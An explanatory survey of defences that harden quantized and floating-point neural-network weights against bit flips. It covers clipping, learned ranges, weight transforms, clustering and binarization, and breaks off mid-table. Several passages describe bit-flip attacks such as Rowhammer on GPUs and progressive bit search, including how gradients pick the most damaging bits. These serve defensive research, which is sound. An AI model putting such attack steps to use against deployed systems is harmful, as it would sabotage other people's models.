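# Hardening neural-network weights against bit flips: retraining, rewiring and encoding, and what they cost

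## How weights are stored and what a flipped bit does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. After training, a computer stores the weights in memory as bits. Memory errors sometimes flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. In a network with tens of millions of weights, most flips have no noticeable effect, but a handful in the wrong places can reduce an accurate image classifier to guessing. Hardening a network means changing its weights, or how the computer stores them, so that fewer flips do serious harm or so that the machine can find and repair the harmful ones. Hardening can lower accuracy, use more storage, require retraining or slow the network down, and the size of these effects varies greatly between methods.

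Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's final outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to reduce the loss, but an attacker can use it to find weights whose changes would increase the loss.

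### Integer weights

Training normally uses high-precision numbers. Before deploying a network, engineers often quantize it by rounding each weight to a small integer q and keeping one multiplier, the scale s, for the whole layer. The network then computes with the weight w = s × q. With 8 bits, q lies between −128 and 127. A common choice for s, used in *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026), is the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 127.

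Computers store signed integers in two's complement. The lowest seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, the sign bit, is worth −128:

q = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

In a layer with scale s = 0.01, a weight of 0.05 is stored as the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. Single bit flips change it as follows.

| Bit that flips | Integer afterwards | Weight afterwards | Distance moved |
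|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| lowest (worth 1) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| worth 16 | 21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| worth 64 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| sign bit (worth −128) | −123 | −1.23 | 1.28 |

The last column gives the flip step, the distance a flip moves a weight. For bit k, counting from zero at the lowest bit, the step is s × 2ᵏ, regardless of the weight's value. A sign-bit flip moves any weight in the layer by 128s, slightly more than the layer's largest weight, so one outlier determines the worst-case jump for every weight in the layer. For example, if the largest weight is 1.27, a flip can move a weight of 0.05 by 1.28.

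The choice of scale affects how much damage flipped bits do. In an experiment on low-voltage memory in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained 8-bit classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and flipped one stored bit in 2,000 at random. With a single scale for the entire network, the error rate rose from 4.63% to 86.01%. With a separate scale for each layer, it rose from 4.36% to 5.51%. The two networks were about equally accurate before the flips, but they differed in how much a flip changed a weight.

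In two's complement, how close two numbers are in value has little to do with how many bits they differ by, and some encoding defences exploit this. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) gives examples with 4-bit integers. Going from −7 to −6 takes two flips, while going from 5 to −3, half the range away, takes one.

### Floating-point weights

Unquantized networks store their weights in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the mantissa, which holds the digits. For example, the weight 0.34375 is 1.375 × 2⁻². The format adds 127 to every exponent before storing it, so the exponent −2 is stored as 125, or 01111101. If the top exponent bit flips, the stored value becomes 253, which makes the exponent 126 and the weight 1.375 × 2¹²⁶, roughly 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead changes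 the weight by about one part in ten million.

In general, flipping exponent bit j multiplies or divides the weight by 2 raised to the power 2ʲ, as derived in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), an analysis of how different kinds of network tolerate flips. For the top bit of an eight-bit exponent, that factor is 2¹²⁸. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight, while flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, which does less damage. Trained weights are mostly smaller than 2 in absolute value, and every such weight has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there goes in the more damaging direction. *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for approximate error correction, finds that in BF16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits, a mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half its size and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size.

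Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how single bit flips affect the accuracy of 19 image classifiers. In eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight in turn. In larger networks they tested only the bits most likely to do damage, in some cases on a sample of weights. They counted a weight as vulnerable if some single flip in it cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. About half of all weights were vulnerable, because most of these networks pass each layer's sums through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A flip that makes a positive weight very large tends to send a huge positive signal onwards, while one that does the same to a negative weight tends to produce a huge negative signal, which the function sets to zero. When they swapped in a function that lets negative values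 through, the vulnerable share of one digit classifier's weights rose from 50% to 99%.

Quantization cut that share to 1–2% on the digit networks because an 8-bit integer has no bit that can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸. Integer weights are safe from most single flips, but they are not safe in general.

### Which weights matter

A large jump in a weight that hardly affects the output does little, and so does a tiny jump in an important weight. Rahaman and Bhunia combine the two considerations in a product that they call damage, or sensitivity:

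d = |gradient| × flip step

Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.02 and sits in a layer with s = 0.01. Flipping its sign bit changes it by 1.28, so d = 0.0256. Weight B has a gradient of 0.1, but its layer has s = 0.001, so the same flip changes it by 0.128 and d = 0.0128. Someone ranking by gradient alone would protect B first, although flipping A should raise the loss twice as much. If B's layer also had s = 0.01, B's d would be 0.128, five times A's. The sign-bit step is the same for every weight in a layer, so the gradient determines the ranking within a layer, but differences in scale can change the ranking across layers.

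Sensitivity is estimated from a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes to a weight, but flipping a sign bit makes a large change. Rahaman and Bhunia therefore checked the ranking with real flips, one at a time, on an 8-bit ResNet-18 (a common image classifier with about 11 million weights) trained on CIFAR-10. Flips in the 1,000 weights with the highest estimated sensitivity raised the loss by 0.0069 each on average, while flips in 1,000 randomly chosen weights caused no measurable rise. The estimate can still be wrong about individual weights, but it separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

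In that same network, the most sensitive 1% of weights account for 19.5% of the total estimated damage from sign-bit flips, and the most sensitive weight is at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median weight. This small group is called the sensitive tail. Many hardening methods work by shrinking, protecting or hiding it, and their overhead often depends on how many weights it contains.

### Accidents and attacks

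Random bit flips have physical causes such as radiation, ageing chips or memory that runs at too low a voltage. Voltage is sometimes lowered deliberately to save energy, which is practical if the network can tolerate some errors. Stutz and colleagues estimate that tolerating a bit error rate of 1% would cut the energy of on-chip memory accesses by roughly 30%. The bit error rate is the probability that any one stored bit flips, assuming that flips are random and independent. Real chips only approximate this assumption. In one chip that Stutz and colleagues examined, errors lined up along columns of the memory, so several sign bits could flip together.

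The best-known way for an attacker to flip chosen bits is Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness of memory chips that lets one program disturb data belonging to another. For years researchers demonstrated it on the memory of ordinary processors, but most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also works on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers rent out. A single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, from 80.26% to 0.08% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Four other classifiers failed in the same way, and the drops across all five models ranged from 56 to 80 percentage points.

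The models in the demonstration used 16-bit floating point, and the ruinous flips hit the top exponent bit, which multiplies a weight by 65,536 in that format. Flips in mantissa bits changed accuracy by no more than a tenth of a point. Lin and colleagues reported the worst of 50 tries per model, each with the flip in a different weight, although about eight tries were typically enough. They found eight flippable bits on the A6000 and none on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. They worked with the card's optional error-correcting memory switched off, and switching it on mitigates the attack. The demonstration shows that GPU memory is vulnerable and that one flip in the right place can ruin an unquantized model. Wrecking an 8-bit model would take several flips at particular places, which requires considerably more control than this attack did.

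An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack makes the network misclassify chosen inputs or classes while keeping its other answers mostly right, so it is much harder to notice. *T-BFA* (2020) reports that 27 flips, out of 88 million bits, made an ImageNet ResNet-18 classify every picture of a hen as a goose. Accuracy on the other classes was 59.35%, some ten points below what an intact 8-bit ResNet-18 usually scores. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) describes a narrower attack that changes the answer for one specific input, such as one photograph shown to a face-recognition system. Such an attack would barely change overall accuracy, so researchers report its success rate separately.

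### Progressive bit search

The standard test attack on quantized networks is progressive bit search, from *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). It uses a small batch of inputs to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. In each layer, it flips the bit ranked highest by gradient, records the resulting loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips the one bit that raised the loss most. It repeats these steps on the damaged network, recomputing the gradients each time, until accuracy falls to chance level or it reaches the allowed number of flips.

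The ranking step orders bits by sensitivity. Since w = s × q, the gradient with respect to bit k is the weight's gradient times s × 2ᵏ, with a minus sign for the sign bit, and its absolute value equals d for that bit. Because this estimate is crude, the search then makes trial flips and measures the real loss. It flips a 0 only if changing it to 1 would raise the loss, and a 1 only if changing it to 0 would.

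On an 8-bit ResNet-18, the search needed to flip only 13 of 93 million bits to reduce ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. On ResNet-50 it needed 11 flips. A hundred random flips in the same ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Rakin and colleagues also tried 6-bit and 4-bit weights on CIFAR-10 and found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed, so using coarser integers did not by itself protect the network. The position of a weight in the network made more difference. In VGG16, another image classifier, 20 flips in the first layer reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, compared with 84.6% after 20 flips in the last layer. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through the later layers, but add that this explanation is probably too simple for every architecture.

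All this assumes an attacker who knows the weights and gradients and can flip any bit the search selects. Few real attackers have this much knowledge and control. Defenders use the assumption anyway because it gives a pessimistic estimate, and because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance tends to fail once the attacker is better informed.

### Measuring robustness

Every comparison starts from clean accuracy, the accuracy with no bits flipped. For deliberately chosen flips, the most direct measure is accuracy after n flips. Some researchers instead report the number of flips needed to cause a given loss of accuracy. That number depends heavily on the threshold. Rakin and colleagues count flips until a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls below 11%, which is nearly chance, whereas Rahaman and Bhunia consider a network broken once its accuracy falls below 90%. The number also varies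 between runs of the search for flips, with five runs against the same 8-bit network taking 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips.

Researchers usually measure the effect of random faults by test error, the share of wrong answers, at a given bit error rate. Stutz and colleagues average test error over 50 random patterns of flips. The same bit error rate means more flips in a larger network, so converting between a rate and a flip count requires knowing how many bits the network has.

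A network's measured robustness to deliberately chosen bit flips depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. When Stutz and colleagues ran progressive bit search on one of their CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 160 flips, test error reached 34.42%. Their own gradient-based attack, with the same limit and many restarts, raised it to 91.18%. High accuracy after a given number of flips may therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the attack missed more damaging flips.

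A network that tolerates random bit flips may still do badly when the flips are deliberately chosen. The networks of Stutz and colleagues have about 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits, so a bit error rate of 0.05% flips about 22,000 bits at random. At that rate, a version with careful rounding but no training against errors had a test error of 5.10%, less than one percentage point above its clean error. In a network of the same design, 160 chosen flips raised the test error to 91.18%.

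Probability explains much of the gap between random and chosen flips. Half of all random flips land in the four lowest bits of an 8-bit weight, where they change it by at most 8s. The sign bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights make up one stored bit in 800, so a hundred random flips miss all of them about seven times in eight. Larger numbers of random flips do hit some of those bits, but to a first approximation each such flip is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and the errors partly cancel. A search picks only flips that raise the loss, and it chooses each one based on the damage already done. A defence can therefore improve results in random tests, which measure the effect of an average bit, without protecting the few bits that do the most damage when flipped.

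Training a network with random bit flips sometimes also protects it against flips chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues limited the size of the weights in CIFAR-10 networks and trained them with 2% of their bits flipped at random. After 160 chosen flips, test error was 14.66%, compared with 20.48% for the weight limit alone. After 640 flips the advantage had nearly disappeared, with errors of 80.36% and 83.93%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, training with 1% of bits flipped at random did slightly worse than the limit alone, with an error of 58.11% compared with 54.47% after 80 chosen flips. This was partly because the training had already raised the error without any flips by about five points.

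## Limiting how far one flip can move a weight

A sign flip in an 8-bit layer moves a weight by 128s, where s is the scale, determined by the largest weight in the layer. Suppose a layer has 100,000 weights, all between −0.254 and 0.254 except for one weight of 1.27. The scale is then 0.01, and a sign flip moves any weight by 1.28, about five times the size of the largest ordinary weight. Clipping the outlier to 0.254 would reduce the scale to 0.002, and a sign flip would then move a weight by 0.256. Flipping any bit would move a weight one-fifth as far as before, but the clipped weight would be wrong by 1.016 even with no bit flipped.

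How far to cut the range depends on how often bits flip. If the layer's range runs from −α to α, then s = α/127. When each bit flips with a small probability p, the expected squared error in a weight is p times the sum of the squared flip steps of its eight bits, or about 1.35 × p × α². Halving the range therefore reduces this error to a quarter, but it cuts off more of the large weights. For weights that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, at a bit error rate of 1%, the mean squared error from both effects is about 0.22 for α = 4, 0.07 for α = 2 and 0.08 for α = 1.5. If no bits flipped, α = 4 would be the best of the three.

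In the master's thesis *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs*, Chitsaz Zade Allaf (2023) computed the range that minimizes squared error in the weights for several common distributions and found that this range shrinks as the bit error rate rises. Squared error is only a stand-in for accuracy, but the test loss of a small digit classifier showed the same pattern.

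### Fitting the range to the weights

Using more scales, each for a smaller group of weights, keeps an outlier from affecting weights outside its group, but each scale takes up storage. *From Arithmetic to Logic* considers the extreme case, in which every weight has its own scale and zero-point (the integer that stands for a weight of zero), and finds that storage nearly triples. A flip in a shared scale also changes every weight that uses it. In a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights that share one 32-bit scale, only about one random flip in 25,000 would hit the scale. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could target the scales directly, so they would need their own protection.

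Another option is to let the range exclude a few weights. For weights of 6, 4 or 3 bits, Rahaman and Bhunia set the scale from the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, which reduces the distance each flip moves a weight by a factor of two to four. They also penalize outlying weights during training.

*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of converting the same kind of network to 8-bit integers. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10 with no flips and at a bit error rate of 0.5%, or one flipped bit in 200. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

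| Quantization scheme | Error, no flips | Error at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One symmetric range for the whole network | 4.63% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 24.76% |
| Range may be asymmetric | 4.36% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 11.28% |

An asymmetric range runs from the layer's smallest weight to its largest, so it is never wider than a symmetric one, and a bit flip never moves a weight farther. Error still rose with asymmetric ranges until Stutz and colleagues also switched from signed integers to unsigned ones, which count up from zero at the bottom of the range. They explain that in an asymmetric range the sign bit no longer matches the sign of the weight. This explanation seems incomplete, because flipping a given bit moves a weight equally far in both formats. The benefit also depends on the bit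 error rate. At 0.05%, unsigned integers gave slightly higher error than signed ones (6.97% versus 6.47%). Each scheme had its own trained network, so chance differences in training may account for part of the gap.

The evidence for rounding is clearer. Software often converts a number to an integer by dropping the fraction. A network can adapt to this during training, so its accuracy without bit flips barely drops, but flips magnify the remaining error. In 4-bit networks with limited weights, dropping the fraction gave a test error of 90.40% at a bit error rate of 0.05%, while rounding to the nearest integer kept it at 5.75%.

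Stutz and colleagues call the scheme in the last row robust quantization. Its range still covers every weight, including outliers, and it adds no training time. It stores only one extra number per layer, the lower end of the range.

Using fewer bits per weight does not reduce the largest jump a flip can cause. With m bits, the top bit is worth 2ᵐ⁻¹ and the largest weight corresponds to the integer 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1, so flipping the top bit moves a weight by 1.01 times the largest weight at 8 bits, 1.14 times at 4 bits and twice at 2 bits. A random flip is also more likely to hit the top bit at 4 bits (one in four) than at 8 bits (one in eight). But a 4-bit network has half as many bits as an 8-bit network with the same number of weights, so it has half as many flips at the same bit error rate. *MCEL* (2026), which proposes a loss function for error-tolerant networks, likewise concludes that reducing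 the number of bits does not necessarily make a network more tolerant of flips.

### Clipping weights during training

Cutting off large weights after training damages a network that relies on them. Weight clipping applies the limit during training instead, so that the other weights can adjust. At every training step, the program replaces each weight w with

min(w_max, max(−w_max, w))

so anything above w_max becomes w_max and anything below −w_max becomes −w_max. The designer chooses w_max in advance. Quantization still fits its range to the weights, but the range can no longer extend beyond the limit.

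The next table gives the results of Stutz and colleagues for 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks with robust quantization. Confidence is the average probability that the network assigns to its answer when no bits have flipped.

| w_max | Error, no flips | Confidence | Error at a 1% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 4.32% | 97.42% | 32.05% |
| 0.15 | 4.42% | 96.90% | 13.08% |
| 0.1 | 4.82% | 96.66% | 8.93% |
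| 0.05 | 5.44% | 95.90% | 7.18% |
| 0.025 | 7.10% | 84.69% | 8.18% |

A limit of 0.15 barely lowers clean accuracy and removes more than half of the error at this bit error rate. A limit of 0.025 is too tight. It raises clean error by 2.8 percentage points compared with no limit, and even with flips the network does worse than at 0.05.

A single limit for the whole network constrains some layers much more than others, because the first and last layers usually have the largest weights. Stutz and colleagues later gave each layer its own limit. They take a network trained without clipping and divide the largest weight in each layer by the largest weight in the whole network. Each layer's limit is w_max times this ratio, or times 0.2 if the ratio is smaller than that. With w_max = 0.2, a layer whose largest weight is half the network's maximum gets a limit of 0.1, and no layer gets a limit below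 0.04. This version had a clean error of 4.71% and an error of 6.53% at a 1% bit error rate, both lower than with a single limit of 0.05.

Clipping also made their CIFAR-10 networks much more resistant to the attack with 160 chosen flips described earlier.

How much clipping helps also depends on how the network rescales the signals between its layers. Most image classifiers do this, commonly with batch normalization, which uses averages recorded during training. Stutz and colleagues mostly used group normalization, which computes the averages afresh for each input. With w_max = 0.1 and a 1% bit error rate, a network with batch normalization had an error of 18.32%, compared with 8.93% for one with group normalization, although its error without bit flips was slightly lower. Batch normalization probably does worse under bit flips because the recorded averages no longer fit the signals once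 flips have shifted them.

Clipping barely lengthens a training run and adds nothing to storage or inference time. However, the network has to be trained with the limit in place, and finding a good limit may take several runs. Per-layer limits also require an unclipped network to take the ratios from.

### Why clipping helps

Stutz and colleagues argue that the smaller flip steps of smaller weights do not fully explain why clipping makes a network more robust. Suppose every weight in the layer from the opening example were divided by ten. The outlier would be 0.127, the scale 0.001 and the sign-bit step 0.128. A weight of 0.05 would become 0.005, so the flip would still move it by 25.6 times its own size. Dividing all of a layer's weights by ten usually leaves the network's answers unchanged, because the answer is the class with the largest output and the outputs shrink together. Clipping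 would therefore not make the network more robust if it only scaled all the weights down.

Their explanation depends on training with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, and high confidence requires that class's output to be much larger than the others. A few large weights can produce that difference, so limiting the size of each weight forces many weights to contribute.

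Suppose a sum must reach 1 when every input is 1. If a single weight of 1 produces it, the range must extend to 1, and a sign flip moves the sum by about 1. Ten weights of 0.1 can produce the same sum with a range that extends only to 0.1, and a sign flip in any one of them moves the sum by about 0.1. Stutz and colleagues call this redundancy, since no single weight is indispensable. Their clipped networks show signs of it, with fewer weights at zero and more close to the largest weight in their layer. With w_max = 0.1, the network is nearly as confident as without a limit, and flipping 1% of its bits lowers its confidence only to 92.97%, compared with 78.43% for the unclipped network.

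They tested this explanation with label smoothing, which changes the training targets. The target probability becomes 0.9 for the correct class, with the remaining 0.1 shared among the other nine, so training no longer rewards very high confidence. If the pressure to be confident makes the network spread its computation over many weights, smoothing should make clipping less effective. With w_max = 0.15, smoothing raised the error at a 1% bit error rate from 13.08% to 29.40%, almost as high as with no weight limit.

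However, the effect shrinks as the limit tightens. Smoothing raised the error only from 8.93% to 10.59% with w_max = 0.1, and from 7.18% to 7.30% with w_max = 0.05. Such tight limits may force the network to use many weights even for a target of 0.9.

The classification margin, the gap between the output for the correct class and the next largest, could also explain the test's results. According to *MCEL*, robustness depends on this margin and on the size of the jumps. Smoothing narrows the margin, so a smaller disturbance is enough to change the answer, whether or not the computation is spread over many weights. The network with w_max = 0.05 is evidence that the margin is not the whole explanation, because smoothing lowered its confidence from 95.90% to 87.41% with almost no loss of robustness. Redundancy has good support, but the experiments do not fully separate its effect from that of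 the margin.

### Learning the range of each layer

*Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges* (Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) presents weight-clipping-aware training (WCAT), which adjusts a separate clipping limit α for each layer along with the weights. Chitsaz Zade Allaf, the first author, gives the details in his thesis.

At each step, the program cuts a layer's weights to the range from −α to α, rounds them to integers using a scale that fits that range, and runs the network. It then works out how a change in α would affect the loss. Weights above α are replaced by α and weights below −α by −α, so a small increase in α moves all of these cut-off weights away from zero by the same amount. The method treats weights inside the range as unaffected by α. The gradient for α is therefore the sum of the gradients for the cut-off weights,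 with the sign reversed for negative weights. If moving the cut-off weights further from zero would reduce the loss overall, α grows.

Adding a penalty of λα²/2 to the loss pulls α towards zero. The designer sets λ, and α settles where the benefit of a wider range balances the penalty.

Many quantization methods stop updating a weight while it lies outside the range, so only widening the range can reduce its error. WCAT keeps updating such weights, so they can move back inside while the range stays small. It also divides the gradient for α by the square root of the number of weights in the layer, because the gradient sums over many weights and would otherwise change α too abruptly. At a 1% bit error rate, a 4-bit ResNet-20, a small image classifier, had 23.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without this division and 83.42% with it, using the same λ.

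The penalty strength sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, as these accuracies of 4-bit networks from Chitsaz Zade Allaf show.

| Network and data | λ | No flips | 0.1% bit error rate | 1% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 92.41% | 91.93% | 83.42% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 91.88% | 91.69% | 88.62% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.001 | 70.07% | 63.26% | 9.1% |
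| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.01 | 69.28% | 66.96% | 36.83% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.5 | 66.56% | 65.11% | 47.26% |

On CIFAR-10, giving up about half a point of clean accuracy raises accuracy at a 1% bit error rate by five points. Losses are much larger on ImageNet, where the strongest penalty lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and the network still loses almost 20 more at the 1% rate.

WCAT was more robust to random flips than the per-layer clipping of Stutz and colleagues, which Chitsaz Zade Allaf reran with a limit tuned for each dataset. At a bit error rate of 0.2%, the 4-bit ImageNet network stayed above 65% accuracy with WCAT, compared with 41% for per-layer clipping and 53% for a method that learns each layer's scale purely for clean accuracy. In a simulation of a low-voltage chip, WCAT needed 140 microjoules per image to reach 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while per-layer clipping combined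 with training on injected errors needed 203.

To test chosen flips, he ran progressive bit search until accuracy fell to roughly chance, and averaged the number of flips over ten runs. The table gives this average as a multiple of the average for ordinary quantization.

| Data and bits per weight | Per-layer clipping | WCAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 2.6 | 5.2 |
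| CIFAR-100, 4-bit | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8-bit | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, 4-bit | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| ImageNet, 8-bit | 1.9 | 6.6 |

WCAT has a clear advantage on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the small-image task with 100 classes, it is level with per-layer clipping at 4 bits and well behind at 8 bits. Even the best of these networks failed after at most about a hundred flips, out of millions of bits. Progressive bit search is a weaker attack than Stutz and colleagues' gradient-based attack, so a better search might need fewer flips.

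WCAT adds no storage, since α replaces the usual scale, and it does not slow inference. Training the CIFAR networks from scratch took 300 epochs (passes through the training data). For ImageNet, Chitsaz Zade Allaf started from a trained network and continued training for 110 epochs at 4 bits but only one epoch at 8 bits. The 8-bit network was more fragile, with 52.49% accuracy at a bit error rate of 0.05%, compared with 68.33% for the 4-bit network. Its shorter training may partly explain this, but it also has twice as many bits to flip.

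### Transforming weights when they are read

It is also possible to leave the network's weights alone and store a transformed version of them. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, multiply each layer's weights by a constant c before storing them and divide by c after reading them. Any error that a flip adds in between is divided by c too. They choose

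c = t / (largest absolute weight in the layer)

where t is just below the largest value that the storage format can safely hold.

One of their formats is 8-bit fixed-point and covers −2 to just under 2 for every layer. Flipping the sign bit always moves the stored number by 2, even in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5. With t = 1.97, that layer has c = 3.94, so after dividing by c, the flip moves the weight by only 0.51. Per-layer quantization in effect already does this by giving each layer its own scale, so a network that uses it should gain little from this method.

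The method helps floating-point networks more, but only if something else keeps the top exponent bit from flipping. As long as that bit is 0, no flip in another bit can raise a stored number to 2 or more, and dividing by c then brings the weight back to roughly the layer's original range. If t is too high, some stored weights reach 2 and have a 1 in the top exponent bit, which makes flips in several other exponent bits very damaging. In the fixed-point format, such weights are too large to store. Accuracy under flips dropped sharply in both formats when t was too high.

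At a bit error rate of 0.01%, ResNet-50 in the fixed-point format had an ImageNet accuracy of 68.80% with t = 1.97, compared with 72.26% without flips. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh credit scaling for the improvement over a comparison run, which had an accuracy of 14.38%. However, they list that run as having t = 1.0, which would mean that its weights were scaled too, so the gain over no scaling is uncertain.

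Scaling needs no retraining and stores one constant per layer, but the computer must divide every weight it reads. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh also tried dividing only the network's final outputs, which takes far fewer divisions. This lowered the clean accuracy of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 56.55% to 54.13%, and it does not suit networks with strongly curved functions between their layers.

A non-linear function can limit a weight even when its top exponent bit flips. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) pass every stored weight through a function such as tanh, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and maps all others to between −1 and 1. If a flip turns a weight into 10³⁸, the network therefore uses 1 instead. They also apply the function during training so that the network adapts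 to it.

With 32-bit floating-point weights and a bit error rate of 0.001%, an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.76% to 0.10%. With tanh and five epochs of further training, it fell from 70.33% to 67.26%. Tanh helped the 8-bit fixed-point version less, raising its accuracy under flips from 48.04% to 62.58%. Accuracy without flips barely changed in these tests. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained from scratch for 200 epochs, tanh lowered it by about a quarter of a point, while softsign, which levels off more gradually, raised it slightly.

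The transformation adds no storage, but the computer has to evaluate the function for every weight it reads. At a bit error rate of 0.01%, none of the functions kept the CIFAR-10 network working, and the ImageNet network lost more than half its accuracy. A limit of 1 is still large when most weights are below 0.5. In a 32-bit ResNet-18, an error rate of 0.001% flips the top exponent bit of about 120 weights, moving each to nearly 1 or −1. At 0.01%, this happens to about 1,200 weights. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh tested scaling and the non-linear functions only on random flips, so how well either method resists deliberately chosen flips is unknown.

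## Clustered and binary weights

Even in a clipped layer, many weights are much smaller than the largest one, and flipping the sign bit of any of them can make it one of the largest. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) proposed two ways of training a network so that it has few or no small weights. According to the attack paper *ZeBRA* (2021), they had noticed that progressive bit search tends to pick flips that turn small weights into large ones. Their code, *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense* (posted by elliothe), includes the log of a progressive bit search attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18. The first two flips changed one stored integer from 21 to −107 and another from −1 to 127, cutting ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to 59.8%.

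### Piecewise clustering

The milder of the two defences, piecewise clustering, keeps 8-bit weights but pulls each layer's weights towards two centres, one positive and one negative. Training adds a penalty to the loss. With squared distances, the penalty is

λ × Σ over layers [ Σ over positive weights (w − m⁺)² + Σ over negative weights (w − m⁻)² ]

where m⁺ is the average of the layer's positive weights and m⁻ the average of its negative ones. The designer chooses λ, which is 0.001 in the published code. The centres are not fixed in advance, since both averages shift as the weights change.

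If a layer's positive weights are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.28, then m⁺ = 0.10. The penalty pulls each weight towards 0.10 with a force proportional to its distance, so it pulls hardest on the outlier and also pushes the three small weights up. Clipping only reduces the outlier. Over a training run, the distribution of weights changes from a single bell shape around zero to two clusters, one on each side of zero.

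Before clustering, the largest weight in this example sets the scale, and flipping the sign bit moves any weight by about 0.28, or 2.8 times the average weight. If all four weights were 0.10, the same flip would move them by only about 0.10. Each would also be stored as 127, the top of the integer range, so the flip would turn it into −1, which is almost zero. The network can tolerate this more easily than a small weight becoming larger in magnitude than its neighbours. Real clusters are broader, so the benefit is smaller.

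Clustering needs no extra storage and does not slow inference, but the network has to be trained with the penalty in place.

### Binarization-aware training

The stronger defence gives every weight only two possible values. The computer stores −1 or +1 as a single bit and usually multiplies it by a scale a that the whole layer shares. A flip turns a into −a or the reverse, so it always moves a weight by 2a, and an attacker can no longer look for a small weight that a sign-bit flip would change by a large amount. The weights also take up an eighth of the space of 8-bit weights.

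Training adjusts weights in small steps, but a binary weight can only be −1 or +1. The program therefore keeps a hidden high-precision number for each weight and uses only its sign when running the network. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true gradient is no use for adjusting the hidden number. The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient, in which the program computes the gradient for the binary weight and applies it unchanged to the hidden number.

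For example, suppose the hidden number is 0.03, the gradient stays at 0.2 and each training step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. After one step the hidden number is 0.01, and the network still uses +1. After a second step it is −0.01, and the weight switches to −1. Small adjustments add up until they are large enough to change a sign. When training ends, the program discards the hidden numbers and keeps the signs. Networks trained with 8-bit weights often use the same method to deal with rounding.

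He and colleagues reported that, with their defences, progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to push CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11% on ResNet-20, and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16. Largely the same group later reported much smaller gains in *RA-BNN*, a 2025 paper on binary networks by Rakin, Yang and colleagues. The paper gives the number of flips needed to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy down to about 10%, taking the attacker's best result from three runs.

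| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 91.71% | 20 |
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit, clustered | 90.02% | 42 |
| ResNet-20 | binary | 89.01% | 89 |
| VGG-Small | 8-bit | 93.47% | 34 |
| VGG-Small | binary | 92.30% | 48 |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 93.74% | 17 |
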